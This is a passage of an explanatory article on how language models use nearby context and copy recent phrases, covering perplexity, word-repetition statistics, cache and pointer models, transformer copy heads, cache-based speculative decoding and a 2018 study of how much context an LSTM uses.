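# Why language models rely on nearby text and copy recent phrases

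## What next-token prediction is, and why a phrase seen once is easy to finish

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, the words and parts of words that make up its fixed vocabulary. Short common words are usually one token each, while a name may be several. In an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". The tokens before the one being predicted are the context. From the context, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next across a very large collection of text. To write, the model picks a token from its distribution, appends it to the context,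 and predicts again.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

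To grade such a prediction, researchers look only at the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take its negative logarithm. If the text goes on with "all", the prediction costs −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the cost is 2.53. Perplexity turns the average of these costs back into a more readable number. In the form that Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) use in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, for a text of T tokens,

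perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ).

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The losses, which are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22. Their average is 1.15, so the perplexity is e to the power 1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among roughly three equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. Half of the total loss comes from the third token. If something earlier in the text had raised that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the perplexity would have dropped to 1.9. A few tokens that the context makes easy to predict can therefore lower the perplexity considerably.

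After the model computes the distribution, a separate step chooses a token from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same context always produces the same continuation. Jurafsky and Martin warn that this text is generic and often quite repetitive. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature adjusts that draw by dividing every logit by a chosen number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At 10 the probabilities of the four words lie between 0.23 and 0.27, so the words are almost equally likely.

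### How a model carries earlier text forward

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates at each step. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list, the cell state, and three gates that regulate it, as a diagram in the University of Washington's *Language Modeling, Transformers* lecture shows. The forget gate shrinks parts of the old contents, the input gate sets how much of the new token enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state reaches the prediction. Anything the network retains about a word 300 tokens back has to survive 300 updates to the same numbers that also store information about all the later text, so the design itself makes distant words harder to retain.

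The transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate vector for every token in its context. An attention head at the current position computes a query from its own vector and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The better the match, the larger the share of that position's content the head adds to the current vector. The head can therefore read a token 3,000 positions back as directly as the previous one, if it is still in the context. Transformers have many such heads in many layers, and some of them mainly copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

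### How often ordinary text repeats itself

How much looking back helps depends on the text. If words occurred independently, a word with a small chance p of appearing in a document would appear twice with a chance of about p². Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, tested this on Associated Press stories by cutting each one in half and counting how often a word from the first half appeared again in the second. In the 1990 stories, "hostages" occurred in about 1.5% of second halves overall. Of the 1,143 stories that had the word in the first half, 638 (56%) also had it in the second. For "Noriega", the deposed ruler of Panama, the figures were 0.8% and 71%. Church concludes that the chance of "Noriega" appearing twice is closer to p/2 than to p². With p at about 0.006, two mentions would occur in 36 stories per million if they were independent, but the real rate was about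 4,500.

Some words show a much smaller effect: "except" rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%, and "John" from 6.8% to 18%. Function words and ordinary first names are much less likely to come back than technical terms and the names of people in the news. A word's rarity strongly affects the chance of its first mention but hardly affects the chance of its second. When Church moved the cut anywhere from 5% to 95% of the way through a story, the estimates changed by roughly a factor of two, which is small next to the effect itself. The method did badly on round-ups of the day's or the year's news because the second half is almost never about the same subject as the first, so the pattern applies to texts that stay on a topic.

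*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) extends the count to words with more earlier mentions. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, a word was more likely to come next the more often it had already occurred in the same 1,024-token window.

The corpora that today's models train on are just as repetitive. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), which proposes a transformer with a built-in copying component, reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training corpus of web pages, already occur earlier in their 4,000-token context. This is a generous upper limit on what copying single tokens could achieve, because many of the repeats must be common words such as "the" and "of", which a model can know are common without looking back. The 500 most frequent words cover about 58% of the tokens in the same corpus, according to *Exploiting Vocabulary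 Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, measured how often tokens recur along with their neighbours in 100,000 passages of 512 tokens from a training corpus. At 47% of positions, the preceding token had already appeared in the passage, and at 11.2% of positions, the next token had also followed it before. For the preceding two tokens, the figures are 11% and 3.4%. So an earlier continuation recurred in about a quarter of cases after one matching token and in nearly a third after two.

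These numbers leave out one group of positions, which Zucchet and colleagues set apart because a small model and a much larger one agreed there almost perfectly, even though similar contexts were rare in the data. In that group, the two-token match was present at 36% of positions and the same continuation followed at 33% of positions, so a match was right about nine times in ten. Their examples include biblical passages that repeat "Abimelech" and almanac entries that repeat "Infant mortality rate" for one country after another. Because the selection favoured good predictions, the nine-in-ten rate can't be applied to text at large, but it does show that many of the good predictions in this group rested on repeated phrases.

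Repeats can also be longer than two tokens. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) counts every block of symbols that occurs more than once in the novel *The Hermit of Far End*, and the longest is nearly 60 symbols. When the text is randomly shuffled, it behaves much like a series of independent draws, and the long repeats disappear.

### Why certainty rises along a repeated phrase

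Given the token "N", GPT-2 assigns high probability to common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". A small calculation with invented numbers shows why any good predictor should do this, and why its confidence should keep growing as the phrase continues.

Suppose a phrase has appeared earlier in a text, and at some later point there is a 1% chance that the writer is about to repeat it exactly. Suppose also that if the writer is not repeating it, each word still has a 0.1 probability of matching the corresponding word of the phrase by chance. The odds of a repeat start at 1 to 99. A match is ten times as likely if the writer is repeating the phrase, so each match multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10 to 99 after one match, 100 to 99 after two and 1,000 to 99 after three. The probability of the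 phrase's next word is the probability of a repeat plus one tenth of the remaining probability. After two matches, it is about 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.55.

| Words matched so far | Chance of a repeat | Probability of the phrase's next word | Negative log probability of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.11 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
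| 4 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 4.6, which is also −ln 0.01, the loss for the initial 1% guess. The total is lower for a phrase of one or two words, but it hardly grows after the fourth word. Five repeated words have a total loss of 4.6 and twenty have practically the same, whereas at a probability of 0.1 each the totals would be 11.5 and 46. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether a repeat has begun, and once the first few words have settled that, the rest add almost no loss. The perplexity is 2.5 over the five words, instead of 10, and 1.3 over twenty.

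The climb is faster when the matching words are rare. Each match multiplies the odds of a repeat by one over the probability the word would have had without one. If the chance of a repeat starts at 1%, matching a rare name with a probability of 0.001 raises it to 91%, while matching a word with a probability of 0.5 raises it only to 2%. This is probably the main reason the climb is so slow in the real text of Zucchet and colleagues, from about a quarter to nearly a third, since many of the matching pairs must be common ones like "of the". Inexact repeats also lower the ceiling. If writers change one word in twenty when they repeat themselves, the probability that the next word matches can never get much past 0.95.

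Some software already relies on the principle that a longer match deserves more trust. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by using a faster method to draft several tokens, which the model then checks together. In *SAM Decoding* (2024), the draft can come from an earlier passage whose wording matches the latest text. The system chooses between this draft and one from another method based on the length of the match, because the model is expected to accept more of the copied tokens after a long match. Transformers may do something similar internally. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs a two-layer circuit that weights earlier passages exponentially by their overlap with the current one, much as the odds above grow tenfold with each word.

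A predictor becomes less certain once the repeated phrase ends. If the phrase has occurred twice before, followed by a different word each time, even a predictor that is 99% sure of a repeat can give each of those words a probability of only about one half. Similarly, the wording around each statistic in the almanac entries is the same for every country and soon becomes predictable, but the figure changes, so the earlier entry helps little in predicting it.

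The calculation is about text that someone else has written. When a model generates text, its own output becomes its context, so copying (raising the probability of a token because it followed similar text earlier in the context) can feed on itself. Suppose the model happens to produce the same sentence twice. A third occurrence is now more plausible than the second was, so its starting chance is higher than 1%. If it has risen to 10%, two matching words bring the chance of a repeat to 92%, up from 50%. This rise in a phrase's probability with each repetition is called self-reinforcement. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it can end in a repetition loop, where the model repeats the same words indefinitely. Sampling at a higher temperature leaves some chance of a different word at each step, but that chance is small when the copied token has a probability of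 0.99.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Nothing in the table depends on how far back the phrase lies. Language models still tend to show a recency effect, meaning that recent tokens influence the prediction more than distant ones do. This could happen for two reasons. First, nearby text is often enough. The word after "in front of" rarely depends on anything a page earlier, so even a perfect predictor would rely mainly on the last few dozen tokens. Second, the earlier page may hold something useful that the model fails to use. An LSTM seems likely to have this problem because it compresses all earlier text into one summary, but a transformer could have it too, despite attention.

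Researchers usually tell them apart by ablation, which means removing or altering part of the input or the model and measuring how much worse the predictions become. If cutting the context to its last 50 tokens barely changes the predictions, that supports the claim that nearby text is enough. It is weak evidence that the model neglects distant text, because the removed tokens may not have contained anything useful. To show neglect, an experiment needs cases where the distant text demonstrably helps another predictor, such as a person, but not the model.

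The third claim is that models copy exact wording, from near or far. This is compatible with the first claim, because a model may need only the last sentence for most of its predictions and still reproduce a phrase from 3,000 tokens back once two or three of its words have reappeared. Testing the third claim requires a different experiment, in which the earlier passage stays in place but its words or their order are changed, to see whether the model still finishes the phrase. Cutting the context is not enough.

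## Cache and pointer models that copy from recent text

Speech recognisers of the 1980s chose between similar-sounding words by combining how well each word matched the sound with how probable it was after the words already recognised. A language model supplied that probability, usually from counts. A trigram model, for example, sets each candidate's probability to the share of times it followed the previous two words in a large training text. Such a model cannot copy from recent text because its counts stay fixed after training, so a word's probability after a given pair of words is the same however often the word has appeared in the current text.

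Kuhn (1988), in *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, gave an example of how a trigram model can miss a word that recent text makes likely. Suppose "man" followed "the old" 10% of the time in the training text and "band" followed it 1% of the time. If the last few sentences mentioned a band several times and never a man, a human listener would expect "band", but the trigram model would still make "man" ten times as probable. Kuhn's solution was a cache model, which mixes the usual prediction with a distribution over recently seen words. The name comes from computer hardware, where a cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of data the processor has just used.

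Kuhn's base model predicted the part of speech of the next word from the parts of speech of the two words before it. It then gave each word in that class its share of the class in the training text. The cache changed only this last step. For each of 19 common classes, the program kept the 200 most recent words and estimated

P(word | class) = k_M × f(word | class) + k_C × C(word)

where f is the word's share of the class in the training text, C is its share of the recent words, and the weights k_M and k_C add up to one. Multiplying by the probability of the class, and adding up over the classes a word can belong to, gives the word's full probability. Kuhn fitted the weights for each class on separate text, and for singular nouns k_C came out at 0.403. If "band" made up 0.02% of the nouns in the training text but 6 of the last 200 nouns, its probability among nouns would rise from 0.0002 to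 0.0122, about sixty times higher.

Kuhn and de Mori presented their cache model in the 1990 journal article *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*. Adding the cache lowered perplexity from 332 to 107 on 230,598 words of British prose from 1961, and a simpler version with one weight for all classes reached 118. A two-page note, *Corrections to "A Cache-Based Language Model for Speech Recognition"*, followed in 1992.

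Later caches lowered perplexity on ordinary running text by much less than two thirds. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test made of Wall Street Journal articles, a cache lowered the perplexity of a five-word count model only from 141.2 to 125.7, according to figures collected in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016). Part of the difference comes from Kuhn's test, which grouped samples of the same kind, such as news with news and love stories with love stories. Kuhn expected the cache to do much worse on the same samples in random order.

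The gains for function words are harder to explain. Kuhn had expected the cache to help nouns most, because nouns come in bursts, but the fitted cache weights were 0.919 for prepositions and above 0.99 for articles. In preliminary tests reported in Kuhn's *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (1988), an even mix of cache and training counts doubled the average probability of nouns and multiplied that of prepositions by 7.5. Kuhn's explanation is that the cache for a small word class holds nearly all its members, so it usually contains the next word. That may explain the high weights, but hardly the size of the gain. The cache records only the recent proportions of "of", "in", "to" and the rest, and these can't differ from the long-run proportions by a factor of seven on average. The base model probably underestimated prepositions for some other reason, and the cache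 partly corrected this. The noun figures are better evidence of repetition, because 25.8% of the time the next singular noun was already among the 200 most recent ones.

Later cache models usually dropped the word classes. In the common form that Tiedemann (2010) describes, a single cache holds the last 100 to 5,000 words, and one fixed weight λ mixes the two distributions:

P(word) = (1 − λ) × P_model(word) + λ × P_cache(word)

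A cache based only on how often words appeared recently does not account for whether a word fits the current context. If "band" makes up 3% of the recent words, it gets the same boost after "the old" as after "she quickly".

### Matching contexts with the neural cache

Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, fixed this by storing the context along with each word. In an LSTM, the hidden state is the list of numbers from which the network computes its next prediction, so two positions with similar hidden states are positions where the network expects similar words. The neural cache saves the hidden state at each recent position together with the word that came next. To make a prediction, it takes the dot product of the current state with each saved one, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. More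 similar states generally give a larger result. Then, with h_t as the current state and h_i as the state saved at position i,

P_cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ × h_t · h_i), summed over the past positions i that were followed by the word w.

The sign ∝ means the program divides each sum by the total of all the sums, so the probabilities add up to one. The program then mixes the result with the network's own distribution, using λ as before.

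The cache has three settings. The number θ controls how much a good match counts. At θ = 0 every saved word counts equally, as in the simple cache of recent words, and at a large θ the cache gives nearly all its probability to the best match. The weight λ is the cache's share of the final prediction, and the cache size is the number of past positions it holds. Grave and colleagues chose these values on held-out text without changing the trained network, so anyone could add the cache to an existing model.

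Suppose the cache holds three words, "band", "man" and "band" again, and the dot products of their saved states with the current one are 3, 1 and 2. At θ = 1 the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, which sum to 30.2, so "band" gets (20.1 + 7.4) / 30.2 = 0.91 and "man" gets 0.09. At θ = 0 "band" would get two thirds and "man" one third. The mixture below uses Kuhn's figures of 1% and 10% for the network's own prediction, plus an invented 5% for "house", which isn't in the cache.

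| Next word | Network alone | Cache | Mixture at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| band | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.190 |
| man | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| house | 0.05 | 0 | 0.040 |

If the next word is "band", the cache lowers the loss from 4.61 to 1.66. If it is "house", the cache raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.22. The loss rises by this same 0.22, which is −ln 0.8, whenever the next word is missing from the cache, so one hit here offsets about thirteen misses.

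Grave and colleagues tested the cache on the Penn Treebank and on three collections of Wikipedia text. Two of these, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, have the same test articles but different amounts of training text.

| Test | Training words | Perplexity, LSTM alone | Perplexity with neural cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 82.3 | 72.1 |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million | 99.3 | 68.9 |
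| text8 | 17 million | 121.8 | 99.9 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 48.7 | 40.8 |

Both WikiText results use a cache of 2,000 words. With only 100 words, the perplexities were 81.6 on WikiText-2 and 44.8 on WikiText-103, so on WikiText-2 a good part of the gain came from words more than 100 positions back. The 2,000-word cache lowered perplexity by about 31% with 2 million training words and 16% with 103 million. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, had already observed that advanced techniques help less as the training text grows. Without a cache, the LSTM trained on more text still had a lower perplexity (48.7) than the LSTM trained on less text with a cache (68.9). These perplexities are averages over all words. Khandelwal and colleagues later measured which kinds of words the neural cache helps and which it hurts.

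The LAMBADA test consists of short passages from novels, each ending in a word that people can guess from the whole passage but not from its last sentence. The cache cut the LSTM's perplexity on these final words from 4,088 to 138. More than 83% of the passages contained the final word earlier on, so a mechanism that favoured recent words would often be right. In a control set, where only 14% of passages did, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. Mixing leaves every word with at least 1 − λ of its original probability, so λ must have been at least 1 − 94/129, or 0.27. This weight suited the test passages but was too heavy for the control set, and Grave and colleagues suggested making it depend on the context.

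### Learning when to copy

The pointer sentinel model of Merity and colleagues does this. Like the neural cache, it adds a copying component to an LSTM, but the weight of that component changes with every word and the model learns it during training. At each step, a small layer turns the current hidden state into a query. The model takes the dot product of the query with the hidden state at each of the last 100 words, which gives each word a score. It also scores one extra vector, the sentinel, which stands for "none of these". A softmax turns all 101 scores into shares that add up to one. The sentinel's share, g, goes to the network's ordinary distribution, and each earlier word keeps its own share:

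P(w) = g × P_vocab(w) + the shares of all earlier positions where w occurred

Suppose the sentinel scores 2 and three earlier words score 3, 1 and 2. The softmax gives the sentinel a share of 7.4 / 37.6, or 0.20, so the model mostly copies. If nothing recent fits and the three words each score 0, the sentinel's share rises to 7.4 / 10.4, or 0.71, though its own score is still 2.

The model is trained with the usual loss, so nobody has to mark which words it should copy. If the next word is in the window, the model can lower the loss by moving probability onto it. If it isn't, the word's probability is just g × P_vocab(w), and moving probability to the sentinel lowers the loss. Merity and colleagues put the sentinel among the candidates because a separate gate, computed from the LSTM's hidden state alone, would need that state to track which words were in the window and which were about to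 leave it.

The pointer lowered perplexity from 80.6 to 70.9 on the Penn Treebank and from 100.9 to 80.8 on WikiText-2, while the number of parameters grew only from 20 to 21 million. The gain was largest for rare words. The model relied almost entirely on a mention 65 words back to predict "rosenthal" after "mr.", a name that occurred three times in the training text. It also copied common words, such as the unit in "increased from N tons to N tons", where N stands for a number. Once it reached back 97 words and predicted "gen. douglas" where the text had "gen. noriega". Merity and colleagues remark that a person with the same context would have guessed the same.

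The neural cache used a fixed weight and needed no training of its own, yet with 100 words it reached a perplexity of 81.6 on WikiText-2, close to the 80.8 of the pointer model, which learned its gate. With 2,000 words, the cache reached 68.9. Training the pointer model with a longer window took much more computation, because it had to run back through the whole window at every step.

### Why attention seemed to make caches unnecessary

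The transformer already has most of what these models added. Its attention heads match queries against keys much as the pointer does, and training determines when they are active. Some heads, such as induction heads, mainly copy. According to Godey and Artzi, researchers largely stopped using pointers once transformers became dominant because they considered pointers redundant.

One of their experiments supports that view. They trained transformers with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then added a neural cache exactly as Grave's team had done for LSTMs. The best cache weight was at most 0.002, and perplexity barely changed. If these transformers had been missing many easy copies, the cache should have predicted some of them.

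A model that can attend to a token may still fail to predict it reliably. Godey and Artzi gave language models a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so every token in the second half could be predicted by copying. With 1,024 random tokens repeated once, the full-attention transformer had an average loss of 13.8 per token in the second half, worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. The whole sequence was well within the length the model had trained on. Random tokens look nothing like ordinary text, so this failure doesn't show that the model misses repeated phrases in a news story.

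### Copy-Paste Language Models

In October 2026 Godey and Artzi added a pointer mechanism, the copy head, to the transformer and trained it with the rest of the model from the start. It uses the final hidden states, from which the output layer normally computes token scores. The copy head turns the current hidden state into a query and every earlier one into a key, and a softmax over their dot products gives each earlier position a probability. Adding up the probabilities of all positions that hold the same token gives a copy distribution, P_copy, which assigns probability only to tokens already in the context.

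Two numbers control how much this distribution counts. The first is the gate, c. The output layer has one additional entry, a copy token that never occurs in text, and c is the probability it gives to this entry. The other is the sink, s, which plays the same role as Merity's sentinel. It is an extra key that competes with the earlier positions for share, and whatever it receives goes back to the output layer. The final prediction is

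P(w) = (1 − λ) × P_output(w) + λ × P_copy(w), where λ = c × (1 − s).

For example, if c is 0.6 and s is 0.1, then λ is 0.54. A token with a probability of 0.02 from the output layer and 0.9 from the copy head gets a final probability of 0.46 × 0.02 + 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.50. The output layer computes c before any copying, so a program can skip the copy head when c is too small to matter. Training uses only the ordinary loss, as in the pointer sentinel model.

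Godey and Artzi compared three kinds of transformer, each with and without a copy head. One used full attention over the context, one used a sliding window that limited each layer's attention to the last 256 tokens, and a hybrid alternated between the two kinds of layer. The perplexities below are for 100 documents of 2,048 tokens from the same collection as the training text.

| Attention | Unmodified | With a neural cache added | With a copy head |
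|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.06 |
| Hybrid | 9.20 | 9.20 | 9.06 |
| 256-token window | 9.65 | 9.63 | 9.24 |

The copy head improves the full-attention model by only about 1% and the window model by about 4%. The window model gains more because the copy head is its only access to anything more than 256 tokens back. It trails the full-attention model by 0.48 without copy heads and by 0.18 when both models have them. In this test, copying single tokens from a distance made up for more than half of what the window model lost by not attending to distant text.

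This design also saves a great deal of memory. A transformer of this size normally stores a key and a value in each layer for every token it can still attend to, or 98,304 numbers per token. The copy head needs only one key of 2,048 numbers per token, a forty-eighth as much. For a context of 4,096 tokens, the window model stores full entries for a sixteenth of the tokens and a copy key for every token. The total is a sixteenth plus a forty-eighth, or a twelfth, of the usual memory, which is the twelvefold saving that Godey and Artzi report.

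The difference grows with longer documents. On documents of 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, the perplexity of models with a copy head kept falling, to between 6.5 and 7. The unmodified window and hybrid models levelled off at about 10 to 13, and the unmodified full-attention model broke down beyond its training length. At the end of these documents, the window model with a copy head was copying from more than 2,000 tokens back on average. Godey and Artzi also hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. The window model found the number 99.4% of the time with a copy head and 14.3% of the time without one. Without the copy head, it succeeded essentially only when the number was within the last 256 tokens.

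The copy head does not fix every long-context failure, though. From 16,000 tokens on, the full-attention models failed this test completely with or without it. The copy head could not help because it builds its queries and keys from the hidden states of the rest of the network, which had become unusable.

On LAMBADA, where the neural cache had done so well, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 46.4% for the window model and from 44.5% to 46.9% for full attention. Scores on most other standard tests changed by less than a point.

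### Why the output layer may make copying hard to learn

According to Godey and Artzi, a copy head can help a full-attention model because of a difficulty in the output layer. Attention can already find the token to copy and add information about it to the current hidden state, but the output layer still has to recover that token from a vocabulary of 49,152. Merity and colleagues described a related problem ten years earlier. An attention mechanism that weighs "January" and "March" equally may blend them into a vector closest to "February", whereas a pointer can only choose a word that occurred in the text.

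The main argument, however, is about training. After each prediction, training computes a correction, up or down, to the score of every token in the vocabulary. To reach the rest of the network, these 49,152 corrections have to pass back through the output layer, which compresses them to the size of the hidden state. That is 576 numbers in the smallest model, which has 135 million parameters. Godey and Artzi found that this step loses more than 99% of the size of the correction signal. The copy head has one score per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary entry, so early in a text it has only a few hundred corrections to compress. It keeps up to 85% of the signal at that stage, and less as the text gets longer.

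They tested the idea with the smallest model. They first trained it on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one random symbol, so predicting the next symbol only requires copying the last. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the unmodified model was right 34% of the time, while the model with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. They then trained a copy head on ordinary text but blocked its corrections from reaching the rest of the network. The full copy head lowered perplexity from 16.34 to 15.85, and the blocked one only to 16.22, so about three quarters of the gain came from the copy head's effect on the rest of the network during training. Consistent with this, models with a copy head predicted tokens better even where they gave almost no weight to copying.

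The third test removed the bottleneck. A model that reads individual bytes has a vocabulary of only 257, smaller than the dimension of its hidden state, so the output layer loses nothing. With bytes, the copy head did not lower the loss (0.6918 with it, 0.6908 without), even though the model used it at least as much as before. This fits the argument, but the shorter context could also explain it. The byte model was given sequences of 2,048 bytes, only about 500 tokens of text, so it had much less to copy from. Bytes also differ from tokens in how hard each one is to predict. The experiment with blocked corrections is cleaner because it changes only one thing.

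Together these results explain why adding a cache to an already trained transformer does nothing, while training a transformer with a copy head helps. The vocabulary was 85 times larger than the hidden state in the smallest model and 24 times larger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. For full attention, the improvement in perplexity shrank from about 3% to about 1%, although the two figures come from different sets of documents. The benefit may keep shrinking in larger models, which have larger hidden states, but Godey and Artzi didn't train any model beyond 1.7 billion parameters.

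### Drafting text from a cache

*Cacheback* (Ma, Gim and Zhong, 2025) uses a cache to save time without changing the model's predictions. It is a form of speculative decoding, the draft-and-check technique that *SAM Decoding* also uses. The model accepts the drafted tokens that match its own choices and always adds one token of its own, so a pass that accepts two drafted tokens produces three.

Cacheback drafts tokens from a table that lists, for each token, up to 128 three-token sequences that have recently followed it. Given the text "the fox", the program looks up the sequences that have followed "fox", then those that have followed the last token of each, building a branching set of up to about 96 drafted tokens. The table starts with the user's prompt and grows as the model writes. If the draft still has room, the program adds sequences from a second, fixed table of common sequences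 from a large collection of web text.

The results below are for Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, on a benchmark that covers tasks such as translation.

| Source of drafts | Speed-up | Mean accepted tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both tables | 1.86× | 2.42 |
| Recent text only | 1.64× | 1.96 |
| Fixed table only | 1.28× | 1.59 |

The speed-up gives a lower bound on how many tokens were drafted correctly from the prompt and recent output. A pass that checks a draft takes at least as long as an ordinary pass, so a model that runs 1.64 times as fast must produce at least 1.64 tokens per pass on average. The model generates one of these itself, so at least 0.64 come from the draft. If the 1.96 accepted tokens include the model's own, about 0.96 drafted tokens per pass were correct.

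That doesn't mean that recent text predicts the next token almost every time, because the program can offer dozens of alternatives at once and a pass succeeds if any of them is right. Drafting worked best when the program matched only one preceding token. A single token has more recorded continuations than a longer phrase does, and Ma and colleagues note that more candidates raise the chance that at least one fits. Some of the correct drafts were just common English, since the fixed table, which contains nothing from the current conversation, gave a speed-up of 1.28 by itself. Translation was hard for every method they compared, partly because the output shares so few tokens with the prompt that drafts have to come mostly from what the model has already written in the new language.

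## The 2018 LSTM experiment on nearby and distant words

The neural cache lowered an LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-2 by almost a third, using only a record of recent words and hidden states. The LSTM had already read that text, so it evidently failed to use much of it. In 2018, Khandelwal and colleagues at Stanford University studied what an LSTM retains from earlier text and how this changes with distance. They altered the text before a word and measured how much worse a trained LSTM predicted that word.

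The 2018 experiment used an LSTM design from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017). It has three layers, with 24 million parameters in the Penn Treebank version and 33 million in the WikiText-2 version. Without a cache, it reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank test, compared with 82.3 for the earlier LSTM from Grave's team.

The usual version of the Penn Treebank is all lower case, has no punctuation, and keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words, replacing the rest with a single unknown-word token. WikiText-2 keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and has a vocabulary of about 33,000. In both datasets, a token is a whole word. Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text of 73,760 tokens from the Penn Treebank and 217,646 from WikiText-2, and averaged the results of three LSTMs with different random starting points.

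The experimenters changed only the text that the LSTM read at test time, not its trained weights. They cut the text off at a chosen distance, shuffled or reversed part of it, or dropped certain words or replaced them with others. A small increase in average loss raises perplexity by about the same fraction, so an increase of 0.05 in loss raises perplexity by about 5%.

### How much text the LSTM uses

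In the simplest experiment, the LSTM read only the last n tokens before each word, with n between 5 and 1,000. With 13 tokens of Penn Treebank text, perplexity was about 25% higher than with all the preceding text. The gap shrank to 1% at about 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. Khandelwal and colleagues call this length the effective context size and put it at about 200 tokens.

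Changing the LSTM's size, the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), or how far back training sent corrections affected its perplexity but not its effective context size. By default, training sent corrections back through only about 70 tokens, yet the LSTM still benefited from words at twice that distance.

The amount of context the model needed depended on the word it was predicting. For words that occur at least 800 times in the training text, removing everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but for rarer words the model needed more than 200 tokens. It predicted nouns and verbs less well when distant text was missing, but needed only the last 10 tokens to predict determiners, such as "the" and "a".

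These differences matter for interpreting the 1% threshold because it applies to an average over all words. If only one word in a hundred depended on distant text, cutting that text could raise the loss on each such word by 1, dividing its probability by 2.7, and perplexity would still rise by only 1%.

Document length also limits what the average can show. *Document Context Language Models* (2015) reports that Penn Treebank stories are about 500 tokens long. If every story were exactly that long, at 30% of positions all the text more than 150 tokens back would come from a different story and would rarely help any predictor. Wikipedia articles are several times longer. The difference between 150 tokens on Penn Treebank and 250 on Wikipedia could therefore come from the texts as easily as from the LSTMs.

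### Word order and word identity

To find out what the LSTM retains, Khandelwal and colleagues gave it 300 tokens of context and scrambled part of them. In one version, they shuffled or reversed a stretch of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, at increasing distances from the predicted word. The scrambling had a negligible effect once the stretch was more than 20 tokens away. In the other version, they scrambled everything from a given point back to the start of the context. This raised the loss when the point was close to the predicted word, but had no effect when it was more than 50 tokens away.

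To check whether the LSTM was ignoring distant text altogether, Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the distant words with a random passage of the same length from the training text. This hurt the predictions more than shuffling the distant words did, so the LSTM was still using which words had occurred, but not their order. At a distance of 100 tokens, "the bank sued the builder" and "the builder sued the bank" would have had practically the same effect on its predictions. They conclude that the LSTM represents distant text only as a rough topic.

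Most of the information about the topic seems to come from content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). On the Penn Treebank, dropping all the content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, while dropping the same number of randomly chosen words raised it by 17%. Dropping all the function words, such as "of" and "the", raised it by about 15%, close to the effect of dropping as many words at random. Beyond 20 tokens back, only dropping the content words had a sizeable effect.

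The 65% increase probably overstates how much information the content words carry. Dropping them leaves a run of words like "the of a in the to", which looks nothing like the training text. Removing all Penn Treebank text more than 13 tokens back takes out even more words, but the increase is only 25%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second test keeps the content words from 6 to 13 tokens back. Even so, a long string of function words may hurt predictions more than having no distant text.

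### Copying a word and inferring it from the topic

A model can predict a repeated word by copying it or by inferring it from the topic. After several sentences about a bank robbery, "police" is likely whether or not the word has appeared. The bank clerk's surname becomes likely only after an earlier mention, since nothing about robberies suggests it. An experimenter can distinguish copying from inference by removing every earlier occurrence of the word and leaving the rest of the text in place. A model that copied the word will then predict it much less well, while one that inferred it from the topic will do almost as well as before.

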